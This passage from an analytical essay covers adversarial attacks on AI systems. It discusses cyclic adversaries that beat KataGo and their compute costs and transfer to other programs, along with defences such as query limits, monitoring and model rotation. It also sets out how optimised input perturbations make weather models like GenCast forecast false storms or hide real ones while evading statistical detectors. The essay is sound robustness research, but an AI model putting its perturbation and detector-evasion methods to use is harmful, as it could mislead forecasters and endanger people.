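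Training this adversary took 1,401 GPU-days, less than 5% of the estimated GPU-days for the victim. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The second new adversary, which passes on its first few turns, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

Both adversaries used 600 visits, so they searched slightly more than the victim when it used 512. The extra search doesn't explain their success, because these two and the gift adversary still won between 55% and 91% of their games when Tseng and colleagues cut the adversaries' search to 64 visits.

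The low results at 4,096 visits are the best evidence that a defence can work. The first new adversary won more than 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended KataGo. Reaching the same level at 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times as much computing power. Progress then stalled, whereas the original adversary had quickly gone from winning at low visit counts to winning at high ones.

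But the ninth adversary won 59% of its games against the same victim at 4,096 visits, so the victim could be beaten at that setting and the new adversaries had not found a way to do it. Slow progress during training is also hard to interpret, because the original adversary performed poorly against deep search for a long time before its breakthrough.

The nine rounds also made the victim weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the final victim was about 107 Elo points weaker than the network it started from and lost 66% of its games against that network. It was still far stronger than any human, but most KataGo users want the best analysis of normal games, so its developers have less reason than robustness researchers to accept a drop in strength.

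### What each side paid

The next table compares the attacks. "Added" counts only the training against the listed victim, while "total" also includes the training of any earlier adversary that the attacker started from. For the original adversary, "added" covers the whole run. The final column gives the adversary's win rate, with the victim's visits in brackets.

| Victim | Attack | Total GPU-days | Added GPU-days | Total as share of victim's training | Adversary's win rate |
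|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 2,223 | 2,223 | 10% | 97% (4,096); 72% (10 million) |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 3,378 | 1,155 | 13% | 47% (4,096) |
| KataGo, Dec 2023 | Gift | 1,861 | 1,697 | 6% | 91% (512) |
| KataGo, Dec 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,476 | 1,098 | 13% | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic with larger ring | 3,671 | 293 | 9% | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) |
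| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 7,337 | 1,005 | 26% | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds | Newcomer, bamboo joints | 1,401 | 1,237 | 5% | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) |
| After nine rounds | Newcomer, early passes | 2,434 | 211 | 9% | 91% (512); 5% (4,096) |

Attacking takes little compute when measured by the shares in the fifth column, but in the nine rounds the attackers used 18 times as much compute as the defenders, 5,114 GPU-days against 282. Both comparisons are correct, but they have different denominators.

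How the bamboo-joint attack's compute compares with the defender's depends on what counts as defense. The attack used 1,401 GPU-days, or 5% of the 28,296 that Tseng and colleagues assign to the victim. But most of that total went to KataGo's original training, which was meant to make it good at Go. The nine rounds took about 6,600 GPU-days, including the original adversary and the eight that the victims trained against, and the attack used 21% of that amount. It used five times the 282 GPU-days that went to the victims' own defensive training.

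The relevant figure depends on the question. The share of total training is relevant to whether making a system more capable also protects it, and it supports the robustness-gap view because a great deal of capability brought little protection. The 282 GPU-days show how little compute a developer needs to repair a known flaw. To find flaws before anyone else does, the developer must also train attackers, so the compute needed to stay ahead is closer to the 6,600.

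KataGo's history is some evidence against the claim that repairs increase the compute an attack needs. The additional compute needed to beat it fell from 1,155 GPU-days in May 2023 to 293 a year later, while the attackers' win rate at 4,096 visits rose from 47% to 75%. The trend isn't clean, because the attackers improved their methods along the way and reused an adversary that had already learned about rings. Tseng and colleagues also suspect that the attack on the December network was slow because of its long series of training opponents and an unlucky choice of ring, rather than because that network was harder to beat. Still, a university laboratory that started from an existing adversary could match the least compute-intensive of these attacks on a strong KataGo network with ten V100 chips in about a month.

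Attack training took about 95% of the computing power in the nine rounds. Faster ways of generating attacks would therefore cut most of the computing power a defender needs, but they would help attackers too, and nobody has measured which side would gain more.

The defended programs do hold up in one setting, boards smaller than 11 by 11, where none of the adversaries won with a cyclic or gift attack. This may be partly because the adversaries had trained mainly on full-size boards. But small boards also leave less room for a trap, and on the smallest ones KataGo may be close to perfect play. Wu considers the 8-by-8 game tentatively solved, though without a rigorous proof. Supporting the cost view requires robustness in games too large to solve.

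### KataGo since 2024

The newest network in these experiments dates from May 2024. That month, KataGo's developers began releasing a larger and stronger design, which Tseng and colleagues did not test because it would have required changes to their attack software. The KataGo project has kept training networks of this larger design, and the latest on its site has trained on about 5.9 billion rows of data, compared with 4.3 billion for the May 2024 network. In April 2026, the project added a bigger network from outside contributors, which became the strongest network with a reliable rating.

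These ratings come from KataGo networks playing one another, so they can't show whether the ring problem has gone away. A weakness that two networks share will hardly affect the score if neither can exploit it.

KataGo's widely reported 2–1 loss to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, in July 2026 also provides little evidence about adversarial weaknesses. According to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper report, Shin received a two-stone handicap, which put his chance of winning the final game at 99% before KataGo moved. KataGo also had to play each move within 20 seconds, while Shin had five hours. He won the final game by 11.5 points in a contest over territory, without wild fighting.

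By August 2026, KataGo had also released transformer-based networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that they play significantly stronger at about the same speed and misread complicated fights less often. Fewer misreadings in customers' games do not show that the networks would better handle positions an opponent has designed to be misread.

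Nobody seems to have published an adaptive attack on KataGo's new transformers, or on any of its other networks released since May 2024. Past results don't settle how the new transformers would fare against one. Tseng and colleagues built a transformer that lost to ring attacks, but it had never trained on hand-made ring positions. Ju and colleagues built a network from convolutions and transformers that recognised rings better than a purely convolutional one (mean squared error of 1.07 versus 2.58), but they tested its defence only on stored games.

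## How much access the attacker needs

In all the attacks on KataGo that took thousands of GPU-days, the attacker could practise on a copy of the program. According to the special-case view, real attackers seldom can, so the results have little bearing on systems that run only on their owners' servers. This claim can be checked, because researchers and Go players have since tried the attack with much less access.

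### What the adversary had

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary under favourable conditions. It could query KataGo's network without limit, and KataGo never changed in response. The adversary could lose any number of games without consequence while it learned, and it started by playing against older KataGo networks. It played about a million games in all.

Anyone who runs a Go program at home has most of these advantages. They are much harder to get against a program that runs on someone else's server, and nobody can get them against a person. Playing a million games against a person, for example, would take 114 years at one game an hour without breaks.

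### The copied champion

The comparison with a copied Magnus Carlsen is stronger if the attacker has everything KataGo's adversary had. Suppose a laboratory could copy Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, as he was on one morning. It could show the copy any position and record the probability of each reply. It could erase his memory after every game, so he never grew suspicious, and it could start with copies of him as a child. A learning program could then spend a million games looking for a kind of position he misjudges.

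Nobody has searched a human mind this way, so nobody knows what weaknesses a search would find, but there are reasons to expect some. Many optical illusions work even on people who know about them. Stage magicians and swindlers rely on predictable mistakes, and chess players sometimes prepare an inferior line because they expect a particular opponent to go wrong in it. People found these weaknesses with far less access than KataGo's adversary had. KataGo may look more fragile than a human champion only because researchers have been able to search it much more thoroughly.

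The thought experiment is a good argument that champions have blind spots, but it is less convincing about how bad those blind spots are. A novice can beat KataGo's adversary, and a near-beginner might have saved KataGo's ring. Go has no known trick that repeatedly beats champions but that a novice could refute, although players have always had good reason to look for one. A champion who lost a ring like this would also be on guard in the next game, and rivals would soon hear about it, while KataGo keeps losing in the same way until its developers retrain it. To make the comparison equal, the thought experiment has to erase the champion's memory, a protection that deployed programs usually lack.

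A direct test is impossible, but researchers could run a partial one by training a network to imitate one professional's moves, training an adversary against the imitation, and having a person learn the resulting trick and try it on the professional. If the trick worked repeatedly, that would strongly support the objection. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the imitation might have flaws that the professional lacks. For example, most of the stored ring attacks worked against the convolutional network that Ju and colleagues trained on human games.

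The opposite experiment would restrict KataGo's attackers to the conditions they would face against a human player, with perhaps a few thousand games, no view of the network's probabilities and no old versions to practise on. The program's history is a rough version of this experiment, since three years of public use apparently revealed no ring exploit. That supports the claim that finding the flaw took unusual access. It is less useful to someone protecting a program, because attackers can copy a program, which they can't do with a person.

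### Removing the access

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary with less access, by playing it against two programs it had never played before. According to *Transfer*, a page on the project's website, ELF OpenGo examined 80,000 positions a move and Leela Zero up to 40,000. The adversary won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo and 6.1% against Leela Zero. A player of novice strength should win almost none, so the two programs evidently share some of KataGo's weakness. However, an attacker that wins so rarely poses little threat.

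Kellin Pelrine, the research team's Go expert, then learned the adversary's strategy from records of its games and played it himself without a computer's help. On the public server KGS, he played JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was the strongest bot available there and had no connection with the research team. He had no access to its network and no stock of practice games against it. *Human games* reports that he won 14 of 15 games. In the game he lost, he captured the ring as usual, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

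| Attacker | Program attacked | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Trained adversary | KataGo, 4,096 visits (its training target) | 97.3% |
| Trained adversary | Leela Zero, up to 40,000 visits | 6.1% |
| Trained adversary | ELF OpenGo, 80,000 visits | 3.5% |
| Pelrine | JBXKata005 on KGS | 14 of 15 |
| Pelrine | Leela Zero, 4,096 visits | 6 of 9 |

Pelrine played only nine games against Leela Zero at that setting, so his true win rate could be anywhere from about 30% to above 90%. Even 30% is far better than the trained adversary managed, although Leela Zero searched less against Pelrine than against the adversary. He also beat both Leela Zero and KataGo at 100,000 visits a move. That KataGo game used a newer network that David Wu had trained for a tournament, which should have been at least as strong as the one the adversary had practised on.

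Pelrine even beat JBXKata005 after giving it nine handicap stones, so the bot had nine stones on the board before he made a move. A top professional with that advantage would hardly ever lose to any human or machine.

Other people have since used the strategy against more programs, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt. FineArt is the important case because its developer, the Chinese company Tencent, has not released it. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could learn an attack on an open system and then use it on a closed one, as has already happened in Go.

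### Why the idea travels better than the program

A person who learned from the adversary's games did much better against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo than the adversary did. Part of the reason is that the adversary's search models every opponent as KataGo. Those two programs often reply differently, which makes the search's predictions wrong.

The adversary's network is also tuned to particular victims. Early in training, the tricks that beat a weak KataGo network did not work well on two later ones. By the end, the tricks that beat the later networks did not work well on the weak one. Wang and colleagues conclude that different versions of KataGo have their own vulnerabilities. It is therefore unsurprising that the attack mostly fails against another program.

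Pelrine understood the purpose of the moves, so he could look for another way to surround a ring if the bot strengthened one side, and he could tell when the bot had detected the danger. He is also a much better Go player than the adversary. This skill matters because capturing the ring only wins the game if the score elsewhere is close enough, as his one loss on KGS shows.

The original adversary also won few games against Tseng and colleagues' transformer because it had not been trained against that model. An adversary retrained against the transformer won most of its games. A developer who sees someone else's attack fail on a new system has therefore learned very little about whether the system would withstand an attack trained against it.

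The objection about access is partly right. Wang and colleagues needed extensive access to one program to find the strategy, but a strong amateur could use it in ordinary play with the help of some game records.

### A champion on playing badly

In August 2026, a much stronger player, Ke Jie, described something similar. Ke is a Chinese professional with eight world titles who lost 3–0 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2017. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a blogger's post on a large Chinese web portal, he said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing the fool. The human plays messy moves, the program follows along, and its position slowly collapses. Ke said researchers had set very weak programs against strong ones, and humans then found they could do the same. He said the method worked even after giving the program nine stones, and that he would certainly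 have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about it.

Ke's remarks closely match the published research, including the nine stones, so they look like a summary of it rather than an independent discovery. The post includes no game record and doesn't identify a program that Ke beat in this way. No established news outlet seems to have confirmed the remarks. His claim about AlphaGo is plausible, since several programs built on similar principles have the flaw, but nobody can check it without access to AlphaGo, which DeepMind retired after the 2017 match.

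The attacker accepts a poor position over most of the board in exchange for one particular shape, and has to know how to finish the capture. Calling this "playing badly" is slightly misleading, because random bad moves lose.

### A champion playing well

Shin Jin-seo's 2–1 win over KataGo in July 2026 is much better documented. *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (천, 2026) reported the result in the South Korean daily Segye Ilbo on the day of the last game, as did *"AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026) in the business daily 이데일리. In English, PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine had won games against it about three years earlier.

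Shin started each game with two stones on the board, a lead of roughly 18 points, but few people expected him to win. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 reported in *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) that he had never beaten KataGo in practice with fewer than three stones. In Lantz's *go lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse estimates that FineArt wins about 90% of its casual online games against professionals who receive two stones. A player with a 10% chance in each game would win at least two out of three only about 3% of the time, so it is reasonable to ask whether Shin had found an exploit.

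Shin Jin-seo lost the first game after KataGo's unusual opening unsettled him. A mistake at move 90 then forced him to attack a group in the centre. The attack failed, and he resigned when a large group of his own died. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that in the second game he chose the flying dagger, a long standard opening that fills much of one corner and leaves KataGo less room to catch up. He won by 4.5 points after 299 moves. In the third game he avoided fights, as he had said he would. 凤凰网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) describes one attack, at move 80, which he used to build territory at the top and centre of the board.

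The flying dagger, which used to trouble Go programs, was the closest the match came to an exploit. But KataGo had trained on it, and the reports describe no blunder there. According to Morse, Shin got through the complications because he had memorised the correct moves while studying with KataGo. He too benefited from having a copy of his opponent, but used it to learn good moves.

The score in the third game also suggests that Shin did not win with a ring attack. In a ring attack, KataGo is usually far ahead until it suddenly loses a huge group. Shin began about 18.5 points ahead and won by 11.5, so KataGo gained about seven points over the whole game, and the game ended before it could gain more. Shin's long thinking time and the limits on KataGo explain much of the upset. KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards and could not calculate during Shin's turns, and Morse believes that its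 special settings for handicap games were turned down. The match organisers may turn these settings up in later years.

Pelrine, an amateur, used a known flaw to beat a strong KataGo bot after giving it nine stones. Shin, the best player in the world, took two stones from KataGo and won narrowly overall. The comparison is rough because the versions of KataGo differed, and the one Shin faced had probably been trained on rings for years. But it suggests that knowing a flaw can help an attacker much more than skill does.

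### Restricting what the attacker can do

If an attacker needs access to a system to find a flaw in it, a developer might protect the system by controlling that access. The Go experiments did not test query limits or monitoring, but their results help in judging whether such measures would work.

The simplest measure is to limit how often each user can query the system. If a Go server allowed each account 100 games a day, one account would need 27 years to play the million games that the cyclic adversary played in training. A thousand accounts would need only ten days, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the server can detect that the same attacker controls them. The server could also return only moves and hide the network's probabilities. This would deprive the adversary of its model of the victim, but the attacker could train a substitute on the server's games, and the 2019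 attacks on simulated robots succeeded without any such model.

Limiting the number of games an attacker can play does little if they have already prepared the attack. Pelrine needed just 15 games on KGS to show that his method worked. If the model's weights are public, the limit has no effect, because the attacker can practise on their own copy.

Monitoring is more likely to detect an attack while the adversary is still being trained. The adversary loses nearly every game at first and then starts to win in a peculiar way, so a server could look for accounts with that history. It would have to distinguish them from beginners, who also lose a lot and play strange moves. A more specific sign is a game in which the program's estimate of its winning chances drops from near certainty to almost nothing within a few moves. Detection would come too late for that game, but the developer could collect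 such games and train the program on them. If the weights are open, the attacker does all the training on their own machines, and the developer sees nothing until someone uses the finished attack.

Regularly replacing the model should work fairly well against trained adversarial programs, which often transfer poorly from one version to the next. It works less well against human attackers, as Pelrine showed by beating a newer KataGo network. It also doesn't stop an attacker who can retrain, as Wang and colleagues did after KataGo's developers patched it. When the weights are public, each release gives the attacker a new copy to practise on, and some users will keep running the old version.

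A developer could instead deploy several models and choose one at random for each game. At the settings in the table, a server that picked equally among KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo would lose to the original adversary in

(97.3% + 6.1% + 3.5%) / 3 ≈ 36%

of its games, compared with 97.3% for KataGo alone. The average is lower only because the adversary had not prepared for the other two. All three programs fall for the ring strategy when a person plays it, so mixing them would offer little protection against someone like Pelrine. It would also make the server weaker in ordinary games, because KataGo is the strongest of the three. For the method to work, the models need different flaws, and even changing from a convolutional network to a transformer did not remove this one. An attacker with the weights of every model could also train against the same random mixture.

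A program that kept learning from its defeats while in use would be more like a human champion, who rarely falls for the same trick many times. But an opponent could then try to teach it bad habits by losing on purpose.

Keeping a system closed protects it only if attackers have nothing similar to practise on. FineArt's owner never released it, and people still beat it with a strategy developed against KataGo. Open weights have also helped with repairs. Wang and colleagues could study KataGo closely because it was public, and they gave Wu game records for its training. Morse describes an online group of enthusiasts who look for positions that KataGo misreads so that these can be added to its training. The owner of a closed program has to find such positions without such outside help.

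## Attacks on weather forecasting models

Attackers and harms are easier to identify in weather forecasting than in other scientific uses of AI. A trader could profit from a false forecast of heavy rain in a farming region, and a hostile government could hide a coming storm from another country. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (Deng, Santos et al., 2025) mentions a French investigation into suspected tampering with temperature sensors at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris, where unusual spikes had coincided with profitable bets on the weather. In 2014, hackers broke into systems at NOAA, the US weather agency, and disrupted its satellite data.

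Attacks on weather forecasting models use adversarial inputs rather than adversarial policies, because a weather model, unlike KataGo, does not play against an opponent. The attacker computes small changes to the numbers the forecast starts from.

### From measurements to a forecast

Traditional forecasting programs solve the equations of physics on a supercomputer, while AI models learn from about 40 years of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) attacked GenCast, a Google model that was the leading AI system at the time and outperformed the best traditional system at medium-range forecasting.

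The attacked version of the forecasting model represents a state of the atmosphere as a table of more than five million numbers. These give temperature, wind, pressure and other variables at different heights across 65,160 grid points spaced one degree apart.

GenCast takes two states, 12 hours apart, and predicts the state 12 hours after the later one. It is a diffusion model, which means that it starts from random noise and removes the noise in many small steps:

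Z_{i+1} = d(X_{t−1}, X_t, Z_i, σ_i, σ_{i+1})

Here X_{t−1} and X_t are the two known states, and Z_i is the current rough version of the next state, with noise level σ_i. The neural network d lowers the noise to σ_{i+1}. Once no noise is left, Z is the forecast. To forecast further ahead, GenCast uses its own forecast as a known state and repeats the process, so four rounds reach two days. Each run starts from different noise and produces a slightly different forecast, so forecasters run the model several times and use the spread to measure uncertainty.

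The starting states have to come from measurements, which rarely fall exactly on the grid points. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft and ships all contribute, but satellites supply about 90% of the data. A process called data assimilation merges the readings with the most recent short-range forecast. For a single temperature, the merged value x is the one that minimises

(x − forecast)² / σ_b² + (x − reading)² / σ_o²

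where σ_b is the typical error of the short-range forecast, known as the background error, and σ_o is the typical error of the reading. Suppose the forecast is 18°C with a typical error of 1°C, and a sensor reads 20°C with a typical error of 2°C. The merged value is 18.4°C. If someone falsifies the reading by one degree, the merged value moves by only 0.2 degrees. Real systems do this for millions of values together, so each source has a limited influence on the result.

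### False storms and hidden ones

Imgrund and colleagues assume an attacker who controls one polar-orbiting satellite, such as a government that operates it or a hacker who has broken into its ground station. They also assume the attacker has white-box access to GenCast, which is realistic because developers have published the weights of most leading weather models.

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to each of the two starting states and solves

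minimise A( f(X_t + δ_t, X_{t−1} + δ_{t−1}) )

subject to mean(δ_v) = 0 and sd(δ_v) ≤ ε for every variable v

where f is the whole forecasting process and A measures how far the forecast is from the one the attacker wants. To fake a gale in London, for instance, A would be the negative of the lowest wind speed predicted anywhere around the city. The constraints mean that the changes to each variable must average out to zero across the globe and must stay small. Because the attacker has the weights, calculus shows which direction to push each number in. The full calculation through every denoising step would be too expensive, so Imgrund and colleagues use a shorter approximation.

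Researchers picked 100 sites at random from the world's 1,000 most populous centres, gave each a random date in 2022, and tried to make GenCast predict extreme wind, heat or rain there two days ahead. They based the threshold for "extreme" on the top 1% of yearly maximum departures from normal weather.

| False event | Rise in noise needed | Average effect at the largest rise allowed (0.25%) | Chance of detecting the smallest successful attack |
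|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | about 0.08% | 30.7 m/s faster, averaged over 12 hours | 3.07% |
| Heat | about 0.08% | 24.6°C warmer | 2.96% |
| Rain | under 0.05% | 221 mm more in 12 hours | 0.20% |

The paper's abstract misleadingly describes this as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements. In the experiments, the attacker may alter every value on the grid, and the percentages are increases in the overall noise. The perturbation is also larger than these percentages. The squares of independent errors add, so raising the total noise by 0.25% takes a perturbation of √(1.0025² − 1) ≈ 0.07, or about 7% of the background error. An increase of 0.08% takes about 4%. Both perturbations are still well within the ordinary uncertainty of the data.

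The team also tried to hide or move three real events. When they attacked the forecast for Cyclone Amphan, which flooded parts of South Asia in 2020, the predicted rain over the target region disappeared, and the storm seemed to drop its rain at sea instead. For Hurricane Katrina, they lowered the predicted wind where the storm made landfall in 2005 and raised it at another site, and the predicted track then led there instead of to the New Orleans area. The attack on the 2006 European heat wave was less convincing because it replaced the heat with temperatures of 5–10°C around the North Sea, which a forecaster would probably question in midsummer.

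### Disturbing a forecast and steering it

Other teams have attacked different models, and they generally found it easier to spoil a forecast than to control it precisely.

Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, attacked FourCastNet, an NVIDIA model that predicts 20 weather variables. They had white-box access and tried to make its 24-hour forecast look like the weather expected after 120 hours. With no limit on changes to the input, the forecast came closer to this false target than to the real weather. Altering only the temperature near the ground worked about as well. When they altered only the temperature over part of South America, the forecast there changed but did not match the target. The team suspects that the effect was diluted because the model mixes information between regions.

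Arif and colleagues stress that their perturbations were smaller than random noise that hardly affects FourCastNet. By their measure, the temperature-only perturbation was 0.565 times the size of the noise, and the regional one 0.105 times. But the noise was spread over all 20 variables, while the attacks changed only one. Per altered value, the temperature-only perturbation was 0.565 × √20 ≈ 2.5 times as large as the noise, and the regional one, which covered about 6% of the map, was about twice as large. The experiment shows that a concentrated, calculated change affects the forecast far more than random noise does, but it doesn't show that the change would be hard to notice.

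In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy an attack loses when it is made less conspicuous. They tried to shift temperature forecasts at chosen places by 9–10 degrees while leaving the rest of the map unchanged. FABLE puts most of its changes into fine local detail and preserves the broad pattern of the input. Against a coarse version of FourCastNet, its changes were less than half as large as those of an ordinary attack, but its error at the target was almost five times as large. Random noise produced a far larger error at the target than either attack.

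Deng, Santos and colleagues attacked GraphCast, a Google weather model, and used a standard program to find storm tracks in its forecasts. They could erase the predicted track of Hurricane Zeta, which formed in 2020. Hiding a storm in this way may be the most dangerous attack. They could also move the track to targets that were on average 180 or 240 km away, but not to targets 480 or 755 km away.

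Their attacker could change individual values by up to three standard deviations, much more than Imgrund and colleagues allowed. Each attack took about nine minutes on a single A100 chip, far less computation than training an adversary against KataGo. An attacker with a weather model's weights can calculate the harmful change directly, whereas the attacker in Go had to discover a whole strategy by trial and error. If attacks are judged by the effort they take, the main obstacle is therefore getting false data into the system.

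### Whether physics-based models would be misled too

The atmosphere is chaotic, so small differences in its starting state can lead to very different weather. A physics-based model might therefore respond to the altered data in the same way. If it did, the attack would show that all forecasting depends on untampered data, not that AI models are particularly vulnerable.

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera, 2026) explains that the test is hard because physics-based models need a starting state in which winds, pressures and temperatures balance one another. A perturbation that upsets this balance may die out quickly instead of growing.

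Some small changes to the starting state can probably steer the forecasts of physics-based models. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) reports that meteorologists in the 1990s computed which changes to the starting state would most reduce the error of a two-day forecast, and that the forecasts improved. Someone could presumably calculate a harmful change in a similar way. Other researchers have used physics-based models to study whether small interventions could weaken or redirect real typhoons.

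*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that very small random errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in physics-based models, but much more slowly in AI models. With larger errors, both kinds of model behaved alike. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent AI models designed to give a range of possible forecasts also miss this rapid early growth.

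Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the difference to training data that leaves out small, fast processes. When they ran versions of the AI model Pangu-Weather with shorter time steps, tiny errors grew faster, and the period of useful forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. The AI models' steadiness thus seems to contribute to their accuracy. But steadiness against random errors may not protect them from deliberate attacks, since FourCastNet was also steady against random noise before Arif and colleagues attacked it. Similarly, KataGo's results against ordinary opponents did not show how it would perform against adversarial ones.

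The most useful evidence comes from testing perturbations made for one model on another. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) did the reverse of an attack by adjusting GraphCast's starting states to make its forecasts more accurate, using knowledge of the weather that followed. This reduced GraphCast's ten-day error by an average of 86% across 732 starting times. The same adjusted states reduced Pangu-Weather's error by at most 21%. Much of the benefit therefore came from compensating for GraphCast's own errors, because adjustments that only corrected mistakes in the data should have helped both models about equally.

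Ueyama and colleagues found something similar when they ran a version of the GenCast attack on 219 extreme rain events, to compare it with their own method for finding realistic ways to reduce rainfall. The attack cut the predicted rain in the target areas by 95%, but in several cases the rain vanished, whereas their method moved some of it to neighbouring areas. The attack also made its largest changes high in the atmosphere, although heavy local rain forms mainly lower down. In the examples they tested on GraphCast, the same changes reduced rain in India and Brazil but not sufficiently in Japan.

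These results suggest that the attack on GenCast exploits errors in the model as well as the real sensitivity of the weather. The size of the effect also suggests this, because forecasters routinely work with background errors many times larger than the perturbation, and these rarely make a two-day forecast 25 degrees too warm. However, a calculated change can do more harm than an accidental one. The results support the robustness-gap view, since GenCast's accuracy did not protect it. They do not show that GenCast is easier to attack than the physics-based models it might replace, because nobody has designed an attack for those models under the same limits.

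Poor transfer between models is not a reliable defence either. In their later study, Vonich and Hakim accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average error reductions from 64% to 10%. An attacker who applied the same rule to harmful changes might find some that mislead several models, possibly including a physics-based one.

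### One satellite and the merged state

Imgrund and colleagues change the merged state directly, but an attacker with one satellite controls only some of the readings that go into it. To compensate, they let the attacker raise the noise by only 0.25%. An average satellite should account for more than 1% of the observation error, since about 100 weather satellites feed the European forecasting centre's system. A polar-orbiting satellite passes over almost every place about twice a day, so it could affect the whole globe.

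This argument covers the amount of noise but not its pattern, and the attack depends on a precise arrangement of changes across variables, heights and places. Data assimilation would combine the false readings with data from other satellites, weather stations and the previous forecast, which might blur or remove that arrangement. The attacker would also have to choose the false readings before seeing the merged state, whereas the experiment started from one that was already merged. A convincing test would send false satellite readings through a real assimilation system, which Imgrund and colleagues did not do.

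They acknowledge the gap and point out that agencies update their forecasts continually, so the attacker would have to keep up the deception until people acted on it. Continual updating could also help the attacker, because each merged state includes the previous forecast and would carry some of the false information forward. Newer AI systems that forecast directly from raw measurements might also remove the obstacle, since an attacker could calculate the effect of each reading.

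Access to the model matters more here than it did in Go. An attacker without the weights might need at least 1,000 attempts to find a perturbation that works. If the agency issues a forecast every 12 hours, this would take 500 days, and the weather would be different for each attempt. Keeping the weights secret would therefore make an attack considerably harder, unless the attacker could test perturbations on a similar public model.

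### Finding the altered data

Weather agencies already discard readings that are implausible or conflict with nearby ones. These checks are designed to catch faulty instruments, not changes made to pass as normal error. Imgrund and colleagues therefore tried a stronger test, which compares the total variance of the data with the variance expected from natural error. They assumed that the defender knows the natural variance exactly and that it never changes, which are more favorable conditions than any agency could expect. Even so, the test would catch the attack at most 3.07% of the time. Two older attack methods needed much more noise, and the test would usually have caught them.

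Imgrund and colleagues conclude that statistical detection is not a viable defence, but they tested only one detector, which ignores the pattern of the changes. Other detectors have done better, though not well enough to rely on. In the FABLE experiments, one method flagged 95% of the altered inputs, but about a third of its alarms were false. Another method raised few false alarms but caught only 7% of the altered inputs.

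Deng and colleagues had more success in the cyclone study after they showed a detector examples of their own attack. At its most sensitive setting, the detector caught 80% of the altered inputs, up from 30%, with no false alarms on the unaltered ones, but at its strictest setting it still caught none. They tested only ten storms. They also did not adapt the attack to the improved detector, which matters because KataGo's defences looked strong too until Wang and colleagues retrained their adversary against them.

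### The case for waiting

Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying large-scale use of AI weather models unless agencies can fully trust their data sources. However, leading forecasting centres are now putting such models into operation, according to Hassanzadeh and colleagues.

Delaying the adoption of AI models would have drawbacks, since they often give better forecasts and run on far cheaper computers. It would improve security only if physics-based models cope better with the same false data, which nobody has shown. An agency could instead run both kinds of model and investigate when they disagree. Imgrund and colleagues object that a check prompted by extreme forecasts would miss an attack that hides a storm, and that AI models sometimes predict extreme events before physics-based ones do. Comparing every forecast would address the first objection, although the agency would have to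 keep paying for the supercomputer. The second objection shows that a disagreement does not prove an attack, but forecasters could still investigate it. A larger limitation is that both models start from the same measurements, so comparing them would not reveal an attack if the false data misleads both.

Agencies could also use data only from satellites they trust, but they would lose accuracy, and a hacker might still break into a trusted satellite. Another option is adversarial training, which Imgrund and colleagues did not try because they expect it to take too much computing power or make forecasts worse. In Go, most of the computing power for adversarial training went into generating the attacks, but attacks on weather models take minutes to compute, so retraining the model would probably use most of it.

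## Attacks on models of proteins and genomes

It is less obvious who would want to attack a protein model than a weather model. A forecasting agency relies on satellites that an enemy might control, but a biologist who uses a protein model normally chooses the input. Most researchers who attack protein models are testing whether a model predicts well because it has learned some chemistry or because most proteins resemble ones it has already seen. Like the attacks on weather models, theirs use adversarial inputs.

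### From a sequence to a structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues. There are 20 common kinds, so biologists write a protein as a string of letters. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. A structure predictor takes the string and returns a position in space for each residue, along with a confidence score. DeepMind's AlphaFold and the University of Washington's RoseTTAFold also search databases for related proteins and align their sequences. The alignment helps because residues that touch each other tend to change together during evolution.

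Genomic models mostly take DNA sequences as input, written in four letters. Some predict what a stretch of DNA does, and others predict whether a mutation is likely to cause disease.

To compare two predicted structures, researchers rotate and shift one until it fits the other as closely as possible. They then measure the distance dᵢ between the two positions of each residue i. For a protein with n residues, the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) is

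RMSD = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n)

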